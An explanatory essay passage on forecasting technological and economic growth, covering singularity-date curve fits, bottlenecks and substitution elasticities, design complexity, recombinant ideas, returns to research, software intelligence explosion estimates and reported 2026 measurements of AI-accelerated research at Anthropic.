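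These successes are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the deadline was almost certain to be met. They are also not independent, since population and output grew together for most of history. A planner using the deadline in 1960 would have learned only that population growth would change in character within 66 years, not whether to expect a collapse, a plateau or a return to steady growth. The same limits apply to the faster-than-exponential curves that some forecasters now fit to AI test results.

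The predicted date also changes when new data arrive. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, found that population and economic output were both compatible with a singularity in 2052, plus or minus ten years. That range does not overlap with the 1960 range. Like the bootstrap intervals around S-curves, the 5.5-year error in the 1960 forecast did not account for the possibility that the equation was wrong. Johansen and Sornette did not expect growth to become infinite either. They noted that population growth had peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their date, and concluded that the world had probably already begun the transition to a new regime.

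Zaccone and Trachenko show how much a population forecast depends on the years used to fit it. In their equation, the growth rate is an exponential function of population, and a constant, K, determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. When they fit the equation to the years from 1929 to 1978, K is positive and the population could become infinite as early as 2053, but when they fit it to the years since 1970, K is negative and there is no singularity. They also describe a scenario in which the population halves by 2064, but they get this result by assuming that a ceiling of 2 billion people, about a quarter of the current population, suddenly takes effect.

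### Growth in steps, and growth with random shocks

Growth that looks hyperbolic may instead be a series of exponentials, each steeper than the last, which never reaches infinity on a fixed date. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Robin Hanson, 2000) models two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, dominated in turn by hunting, farming and industry. Output grew roughly a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before.

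On a hyperbola, growth accelerates continuously, so the recent growth rate contains information about the next few decades. In Hanson's account, growth can stay steady for a long time and then jump with little warning in the data. He extended the pattern to suggest that another growth mode might appear within the next century, in which the economy would double in days rather than years. He called this suggestion weak, which it is, since it rests on only two earlier transitions. Historical estimates of output are too rough to settle which description is right, because scholars derived many of the ancient figures from guesses about population and living standards.

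David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, kept the accelerating growth but added chance. The 1960 fit treated each gap between the curve and the data as an isolated error. But a plague or a war leaves fewer people and less wealth to grow from, so its effects carry forward. Roodman used a stochastic model, in which random shocks continually hit growth and each one changes the starting point for later growth. The model produces a range of possible futures, which gives a probability distribution for the singularity date.

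Roodman fitted his model to world output since 10,000 BCE and found that it made an eventual explosion almost certain, with a median date of 2047. He took this as a sign that the human economy is unstable over long periods and could shoot up or crash, not that output would become infinite. His model handles shocks better than the 1960 equation, but both assume that one feedback rule has operated throughout. That rule has been in doubt since people in richer countries began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer produces extra people to have ideas. AI that could do research might restore the feedback.

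### Vinge's singularity

In writing about AI, "singularity" can also mean the point at which our existing models of the world stop working and people can no longer foresee what comes next. This meaning does not require any quantity to become infinite. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he presented at a NASA symposium. He argued that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own, whether in computers, in networks or by enhancing human minds, and that this intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence.

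A mathematical singularity is a property of an equation, and the fitted constants determine its date. Vinge's singularity is a limit on what people can predict, so it could occur while every measurable quantity was finite. A growth curve could also reach infinity without anything unpredictable happening, as the population curve did. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he based these dates largely on the progress of computer hardware, not on a hyperbolic fit.

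In *Some Skepticism*, his contribution to a 1998 collection of responses to Vinge, Hanson criticised the argument. He accepted that machines might become more intelligent than people, but found little support for the claim that runaway progress would follow. Intelligence that can improve itself need not do so ever faster, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. He also rejected the idea that nothing can be foreseen beyond a certain point, and thought that foresight fades gradually with distance, as it always has. Economists' models of competition and trade do not depend on how clever the participants are, so they should be of some use in predicting a world of much smarter ones.

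Vinge's claim is still plausible for the details of such a world, since nobody can list the inventions of a mind that understands more than they do. Hanson's objection applies to broad quantities such as wages, prices and growth rates. In his paper on growth modes, he tries to forecast growth after the transition and gives the economy a doubling time of days.

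## How advances that depend on one another set the pace

A fitted curve describes a technology as a single quantity, but most milestones depend on several advances that affect one another. Models of these links can explain why progress is fast or slow, and sometimes why it stops, but they require more knowledge than a curve because the forecaster has to know which advances depend on which.

### Waiting for the last component

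A factory that built goods from molecules would need tools to place the molecules, a way to catch errors and a supply of very pure raw materials. It could not run until the last of these was ready. Suppose a milestone needs five components, each with an 80% chance of being ready by 2040. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five are ready is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

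Every component will probably meet the date, but the milestone will probably miss it.

A forecaster who gives a milestone the typical date of its components will be much too early. Suppose a milestone needs five components, and each arrives at random, at a constant rate, after an average wait of ten years. Any one of them has an even chance of arriving within 7 years, but it takes 20 years to reach an even chance of having all five.

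Independence is often a bad assumption, because the same events can help or hurt every component. Suppose funding is equally likely to be generous or poor, and each component has a 95% chance of success with generous funding and 65% with poor funding. Each component still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed rises from 33% under independence to 44%. If the components always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%. Competition for the same money can instead lower the chance below 33%.

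Alternative routes help too. If a second, independent design needs five other components with the same odds, the chance of completing at least one design is 55%. If the ten components instead form five interchangeable pairs, so that each has a backup, the chance is 82%.

Long chains of conditions can make a milestone look less likely than it is. Someone who lists 20 conditions and gives each a 90% chance will conclude that the milestone has a 12% chance. But each probability should assume that all the earlier conditions have held, and if 19 difficult things have gone well, the twentieth probably will too. Few people write down 99% for any step, so splitting a step in two usually lowers the final estimate even when nothing about the technology has changed. Such lists also tend to follow one route to the milestone and ignore the others. A list can also make the milestone look too likely by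 leaving out a prerequisite that nobody has thought of, which is hard to avoid when the constraints are unknown.

### When most of the work becomes free

Even when all of a technology's components work, some may improve much faster than others. The slowest necessary part, called a bottleneck, then limits the whole technology however fast the rest improve. Economists also speak of weak links, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats the common example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

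The usual model is the constant-elasticity production function. Suppose output Y depends on two kinds of work, X and Z:

Y = (aX^ρ + (1 − a)Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

X and Z both start at 1, and a is X's initial share of total cost. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If X becomes 1% more expensive relative to Z, users cut their use of X relative to Z by σ%.

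When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the equation becomes

Y = 1 / (a/X + (1 − a)/Z)

Suppose X is 90% of the work, and machines can do an unlimited amount of it for free. The term a/X disappears, which leaves Y = 1/0.1. Output rises tenfold but no further, because Z has not changed.

That result assumes that the people who used to do X do not help with Z. If people did all the work at the start, and those who did X are just as good at Z, ten times as many people now do Z and output rises a hundredfold. The table shows the increase in output under each assumption.

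| Elasticity σ | Remaining work unchanged | Freed workers move to the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

When the two kinds of work substitute easily for each other, the plentiful kind replaces the scarce kind and there is no bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 or more, unlimited X alone makes output unlimited.

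It is hard to tell from early results which case applies. If X doubles, output rises by a factor of 1.82 when σ is 0.5 and 1.88 when σ is 2. If X increases a millionfold, the factors are 10 and 810,000. Like the ceiling of an S-curve, σ determines how far growth can go but has almost no effect on early growth.

### Evidence on bottlenecks to automation

Conversable Economist quotes the economist Charles Jones, who says that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A forecaster in 1970 who knew the whole future path of computing could still have badly misjudged economic growth, which stayed at about 2% a year.

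Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers' share of income in American business peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since dropped to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity of substitution below 1 predicts this decline, because the price of the plentiful input falls faster than its use grows. Studies of how easily machines in general replace labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks and use 0.3.

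With that value, total output would rise by less than a fifth if all the cognitive work that could be done at a computer, taken to be a third of the economy, yielded unlimited free output. This calculation assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the same equation would give a gain of about 48%.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business since 1950, and by 2060 incomes are only 13% higher than on the old trend. The simulation has three possible endings, which are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth keeps rising slowly.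 If about 3% of tasks always need people, growth falls to about 0.5% a year.

In the faster version, every industry automates as quickly as computer manufacturing has. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. That date is no more reliable than any other singularity date. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

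The weakest part of this work is the measurement of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum figure for how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The timing of automation matters too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's argument sensible but expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones allows. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks doesn't settle this dispute. Jones and Tonetti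 let machines replace people completely within each task, so the bottleneck lasts only until machines can do the remaining tasks. Past elasticities are little help in predicting when that will happen. A similar dispute concerns whether a shortage of computing power would hold back AI systems that do AI research.

Bottlenecks also delay some milestones more than others. Economic growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over nearly all the weak links, but an AI system can reach a given skill at programming while every other industry stays the same. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links may make some dangers arrive sooner. An attacker needs to break only one link, so an AI system that was superhuman at software alone could help someone hack the financial system.

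### Links between the parts of a design

Bottlenecks can also arise inside a single product, because changing one part often forces changes to others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled how this slows the fall in a technology's cost. Their product has n components, each with its own cost, and a change to one component affects d components, including itself. Inventors improve the product by trial and error:

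1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

After many attempts, t, the cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The constant γ describes how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The number of components, n, does not affect the exponent, so a product with many parts can improve quickly if few of them depend on one another.

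The case γ = 1 shows where the exponent comes from. Halving the cost of a single independent component also halves the chance that the next random draw will be an improvement. With three linked components, all three draws have to be low together, so halving their cost cuts the chance of success to an eighth. Inventors then need eight times as many attempts in total to halve the cost.

If the cumulative number of attempts doubles every five years, the cost halves every five years when d is 1, every 15 years when d is 3 and every 50 years when d is 10.

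In most real products, some components have more links than others. A component can improve whenever inventors change any part that affects it, so how fast it improves depends on the easiest of these changes. The slowest component to improve eventually sets the pace for the whole product. McNerney and colleagues call the number of components affected by the easiest change that can improve this one the design complexity, d*, and it replaces d in the exponent.

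If one component of a product improves much more slowly than the rest, it eventually accounts for most of the product's cost. The total cost then stays flat for long periods and occasionally drops sharply. Someone who saw only one flat period could easily mistake it for a permanent limit. The cost falls more smoothly when several components are equally slow to improve.

McNerney and colleagues compared their predicted curve with the cost histories of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors, which all roughly follow power laws. This supports the curve's shape, but other mechanisms also produce power laws. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring design complexity, d*, from engineers' charts of which parts affect which, and checking whether more complex designs had improved more slowly. McNerney and colleagues left that test to later work and noted that γ is hard to measure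 separately.

The model also leaves out that engineers don't choose changes at random and can redesign a product to reduce the links between its parts. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this and similar models for ignoring the exchange between science and technology. Costs in the model can fall towards zero indefinitely, so it can help explain how fast a technology improves but not how far it can improve.

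### New ideas from combinations of old ones

Dependence can also speed up progress, since each advance gives inventors something new to build on. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models research as combining existing ideas, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. The number of possible pairs of A ideas is A(A − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of A.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example in which 1% of pairs of ideas are useful. The first 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield 61 more. Growth looks roughly exponential for several rounds and then speeds up sharply. There are 1.6 million untested pairs by round five and 153 million by round six.

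But testing them costs money. At $1 million per test, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for 21 million tests, enough for round five but not round six. From then on, the research budget limits progress, and the supply of ideas hardly matters. Even at $1,000 per test, the same money would have paid for only one more round.

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write Weitzman's rule for the growth of knowledge as

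dA/dt = sY / Φ(A)

Here Y is economic output, s is the share of it spent on research, and Φ(A) is the expected cost of producing one useful idea. As untested combinations pile up, Φ(A) settles at a constant. Knowledge then grows in proportion to the research budget, the budget grows with the economy, and the economy grows with knowledge and capital, which produces steady exponential growth. In Weitzman's model, the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth.

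The model therefore offers a reason why faster-than-exponential growth might give way to a constant rate long before any singularity date. But this result depends on the assumption that the difficulty of finding a useful idea levels off. Growth can slow or stop if good combinations become harder to find, and it can explode if they become easier.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones combines Weitzman's idea with the assumption that combinations vary in quality. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates this with a bell curve centred on zero. When the best existing technology is at zero, an inventor needs two tries on average to beat it. At one standard deviation, the average is about six tries, and at five it is more than three million. The supply of combinations can grow fast enough to offset this and keep progress steady if researchers can sort through them for free, but progress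 slows if each one costs money to examine.

That condition looks hard to meet for long. Just 266 ideas can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe. The same article describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which researchers gradually lose the ability to search such a large space. AI could search further than people, but Agrawal and his colleagues think it would eventually face the same problem.

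### Whether progress spreads between technologies

If inventions build on one another, fast progress in one field should predict fast progress in the fields that use it. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) tested this in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, using nearly 10 million American patents in about 650 fields. They used citations to measure how much each field draws on each of the others.

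In one model, a field's growth depends on its own research effort and on growth in the fields it cites. In an example with two technologies, research effort grows at 2% a year in one and 5% in the other. If the technologies are unconnected, knowledge in each grows at the same rate as its research effort. If each draws equally on both, the rates become 2.75% and 4.25%, so the connection speeds up the slower technology and slows the faster one.

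Pichler and colleagues fitted the network model to data from 1947 to 2002 and forecast the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. Using only information available in 2002, the model reduced the average error by about 20 percentage points compared with standard forecasts based only on each field's own past. Adding the actual later growth of the neighbouring fields increased the reduction to 28 points. No forecaster would have that information in advance, but the comparison shows how closely the fields move together.

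Without the future information, the network model had a lower average error in 63% of fields but was significantly worse in 18%. It also forecasts the number of patents, which may rise without any product getting better or cheaper. More importantly for a new technology, the model's list of fields is fixed, so it can't forecast a breakthrough that creates a new field. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) adds that an industry's position in the network matters as well as how inventive its neighbours are, and describes how shocks spread between sectors as still uncertain.

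### Successive S-curves and the airspeed record

Successive S-curves can add up to a long, smooth trend. Suppose three technologies follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 and inflection points in years 10, 20 and 30, each with an initial growth rate, r, of 0.5 a year. The table compares their sum with an exponential curve that rises tenfold every decade, and shows what happens if a fourth technology follows with a ceiling of 10,000.

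| Year | Exponential | Three technologies | Four technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 57 | 67 | 67 |
| 25 | 181 | 178 | 184 |
| 30 | 571 | 609 | 676 |
| 35 | 1,807 | 1,034 | 1,793 |
| 40 | 5,715 | 1,103 | 6,103 |

Until year 25, the total stays close to the exponential trend and barely depends on whether a fourth technology is coming. By year 40, the total without a fourth technology is less than a fifth of the trend value. The trend continues only as long as successors keep arriving, and past totals contain almost no information about the next successor.

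The world airspeed record followed a similar course. *Absolute Blackbirds* (Rhodes, 2011) gives the first recognised record as 25.6 miles per hour (41 km/h), which Alberto Santos-Dumont set in France in 1906. On 28 July 1976, Eldon Joersz and George Morgan flew an American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft at 3,529.56 km/h, according to an interview published by the FAI, the body that certifies aviation records (*Eldon Joersz*, 2016). Over those 70 years the record doubled about every 11 years on average. The 1976 record still stands. If the earlier pace had continued, the record would have reached about 86,000 km/h by 2026, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

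Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* interprets the history as three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. It calls the last generation ramjets, engines that compress air using only their forward speed. But the official file on the same aircraft's closed-circuit record, reproduced in This Day in Aviation's *27 July 1976*, classes the aircraft as a turbojet. On that classification, the plateau came at the end of the turbojet generation.

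The slowdown had begun before the last record. The previous record, set in 1965, was about 3,330 km/h, and the SR-71 beat it by only 6% 11 years later. At the average pace, the record would have doubled in that time. Joersz told the FAI that the aircraft could go no faster once the air in the engine's compressor reached 427 °C, and that he flew the record at that limit.

The limit applied to one engine design, and another design might have raised it. But Joersz told Rhodes that after 1976 the aerospace industry turned from speed and altitude to manoeuvrability and stealth. Astral Codex Ten argues that a good engineer could have calculated the maximum speed of the last engines, and that a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for their successor. The engineer's task was much easier because the temperature limit was known, while the economist would have had to foresee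 what air forces would want for the next fifty years.

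## Diminishing returns to research, and research that speeds itself up

Many technologies have kept improving at a steady rate only because more and more people worked on them. Research has diminishing returns when each additional unit of effort yields less improvement than the last, and growing effort can hide this for decades. If machines could do the research, effort would grow along with the technology. Whether progress would then speed up or slow down depends on two exponents in an equation that economists use to describe research.

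### The idea production function

The equation gives the rate at which technology improves:

dA/dt = d L^s A^p

Here A is the level of technology, L is research effort (such as the number of researchers), and d is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent s measures how much extra effort helps. If s is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume s is below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If s is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

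The exponent p measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If p is 0, they have no effect, and a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year. If p is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier, for example by providing better tools. When p is 1, a team of fixed size produces exponential growth in A. If p is negative, past discoveries make new ones harder, because researchers have already made the easy ones.

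Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = d L^s A^(p − 1)

When p is below 1, the last term shrinks as technology advances, so the growth rate falls unless effort rises. If effort grows at a constant rate n, technology settles into exponential growth at the rate sn/(1 − p).

Suppose s is 1, p is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 5% a year. Technology then grows by 10% a year indefinitely, even though each researcher's contribution to that percentage halves every 14 years. If the number of researchers then stops growing, technology's growth rate falls to 5% over the next 20 years. Technology improves fourfold in that time, compared with more than sevenfold on the old trend. A curve fitted to the earlier years would not predict this slowdown, because the cause is a later change in hiring.

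### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this pattern in real industries. They defined research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. American corn yields roughly doubled between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between fivefold and 23-fold, depending on which kinds of research are counted. In medicine, the paper measures output by the number of new drugs approved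 in the United States, and finds that research productivity fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure but questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. If a team of plant breeders raises yields by two bushels per acre every year, that is 2% growth when the yield is 100 bushels and 1% when it is 200. Bloom and colleagues would count this as a halving of research productivity, although the team adds as much grain as before. The choice of benchmark matters even more for chips. Transistor density rose about a millionfold over 40 years of Moore's law, so each researcher in the 2010s added more than 50,000 times as many transistors per year as one in the 1970s.

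Effort is hard to measure too. A chip company's research budget also pays for work on speed, power use and reliability, which transistor density does not reflect. If that share of the budget has grown, the figures overstate the decline. Counting new drugs has a similar weakness, since a slight variation on an existing medicine counts as much as a cure for a fatal disease.

Whether a feedback loop could sustain itself depends on how many times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Falling research productivity does not show this either. In steady growth the ratio is s/(1 − p), and when p is below 1 it exceeds 1 exactly when s + p does. Chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, a ratio of nearly five. For corn, a single doubling of yield took between two and five doublings of effort, a ratio well below 1. Research productivity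 fell steeply in both cases, but only chip research had returns high enough to sustain a feedback loop. The ratio for chips is probably too high, because it treats all the gains from better equipment and design software as results of the researchers' work.

### When the technology does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. Better software lets the same computers run more of these systems, so research effort L grows in proportion to A. The idea production function becomes

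dA/dt = c A^(s + p)

where c is a constant. If s + p is 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, it is hyperbolic, and below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The ratio between one doubling time and the one before is 2^(1 − s − p). At an s + p of 1.2 each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and at 0.8 it takes about 15% longer.

The table shows the total time needed for a given number of doublings, with the length of the first doubling as the unit.

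| Doublings | Improvement | s + p = 0.8 | s + p = 1 | s + p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| No end | infinite | never | never | 7.7 |

Technology still improves without limit at 0.8, but a millionfold improvement takes 14 times as long as at 1.2. If the first doubling took a year, technology at 1.2 would become infinite within eight years. As with the singularity dates fitted to world population, the equation must have stopped applying by that date.

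Physical limits guarantee that research that speeds itself up would eventually stop accelerating. Any task takes some minimum number of computing steps, so software on a fixed stock of chips can become only so efficient. Each chip performs a finite number of steps per second, and each step uses energy. Experiments also take time, because many computing steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones and signals cannot travel faster than light. Building more chips would allow more computation, but faster software does not by itself speed up factories or power stations.

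In this case the ceiling greatly affects how far the technology goes but has little effect on when it stops improving. At an s + p of 1.2, software that could improve a thousandfold would reach its ceiling after 5.8 units of time, and software that could improve a billionfold would reach its ceiling after 7.6.

### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AI automated AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A software intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in AI progress from better software alone, without more chips.

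In a follow-up later that year, Davidson and Houlden modelled how fast and how large such an explosion would be. Three of their main inputs are the initial speed-up from full automation, the remaining distance to the limits of software, and the returns to software research, r, which is the same ratio of technology doublings to effort doublings as above. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If s is 1, s + p ranges from −0.5 to 1.7. At the bottom of the range, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, and at the top it takes about 40% less time.

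They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Many of the inputs are educated guesses, so these percentages mostly reflect the judgement of two informed people, and a reader with different guesses could get very different results from the same model.

To estimate r better, researchers need records of how much effort went into a piece of software and how much it improved, but AI companies publish neither. Estimates for image recognition, language models and systems that learn by trial and error fall on both sides of 1 and have wide error ranges.

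The simple equation also treats all progress as one quantity. The 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two effects of better technology, with one parameter for how much more research AI can do with the same computing power and another for how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. More efficient AI systems add to the supply of research labour, but necessary tasks that still need people can hold up the rest. More capable systems remove these bottlenecks.

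### Whether scarce compute would stop the feedback

AI researchers also need computing power (compute) to test their ideas. If software improves while the number of chips stays fixed, a growing population of AI researchers has to share the same chips. Whether this would stop the feedback depends on how easily research labour can substitute for compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this, as it does for the inputs involved in any other bottleneck.

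Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion requires when AI can fully replace human researchers but the stock of chips is fixed. In the notation used here, where γ is the weight of compute in research, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, s + p must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, p + (1 − γ)s must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, p alone must exceed 1.

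If s and p are both 0.6, their total is 1.2, which is explosive. With the same values, if σ is 1 and compute has half the weight, the relevant sum is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and progress slows down. If σ is below 1, even unlimited labour cannot raise research effort above a fixed maximum, so only p can keep growth accelerating. Whitfill and Wu consider a p above 1 fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

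The estimate of σ comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, high enough to allow an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and supposed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest models. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, not its raw compute. Compute became cheaper, but models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The economic model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from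 zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of large experiments in every year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts included sales and operations staff, and Whitfill and Wu estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

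In response to the bottleneck argument, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for each experiment and training run, so the same chips can run more of them. This holds if researchers can test ideas on models of a fixed size, but not if experiments must match the newest models, because better algorithms then improve the experiments and those models in equal proportion. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether results from small models hold for large ones. Researchers already extrapolate from small experiments, and a fixed ability to do so would not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but AI researchers that kept getting better at it could ease the bottleneck.

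Shortages of things other than compute for experiments could also hold back research that speeds itself up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms directly affect the search for further algorithms. In the second, they produce more capable AI, which then helps with the search. The second loop could weaken if there is too little human labour, data, or compute for training or for running the AI researchers.

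### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

Until 2026 almost all of this was theory, because only the AI companies knew how much their systems were helping with research. That September Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

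Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. AI worked alongside people on more than 90% of the research but was not fully autonomous in any of it. About 30,000 AI agents worked on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

If the 26% of the work that Claude led took no time and everything else went on as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because AI also helped with most of the other 74%, or smaller, because people still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what.

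Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that each line was as useful and concise as before. Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, disagree.

METR made a more direct measurement. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They relied partly on an index that combines models' scores on many tests, and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

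- The index was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values between 1.1 and 2.9.
- Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, those a computer can grade, but it would not have been surprised by a true factor near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottlenecks to progress.

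Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an economist would need to estimate σ or r. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions.

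The published index also has weaknesses. Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of the tests, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how well results on tasks with clear answers apply to more complex work. Anthropic's earlier models may also have scored below their true ability, which would make later progress look faster. But an analysis of released models alone would miss part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

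Even the people best placed to judge could not say exactly when this acceleration passed a given level. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic claimed that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version that it might plausibly have passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

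### What a doubled pace implies

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have increased the supply of research labour by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3, because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.
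2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or between fourfold and ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so by now the increase may have to be about tenfold.

The result is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and each step depends on assumed values.

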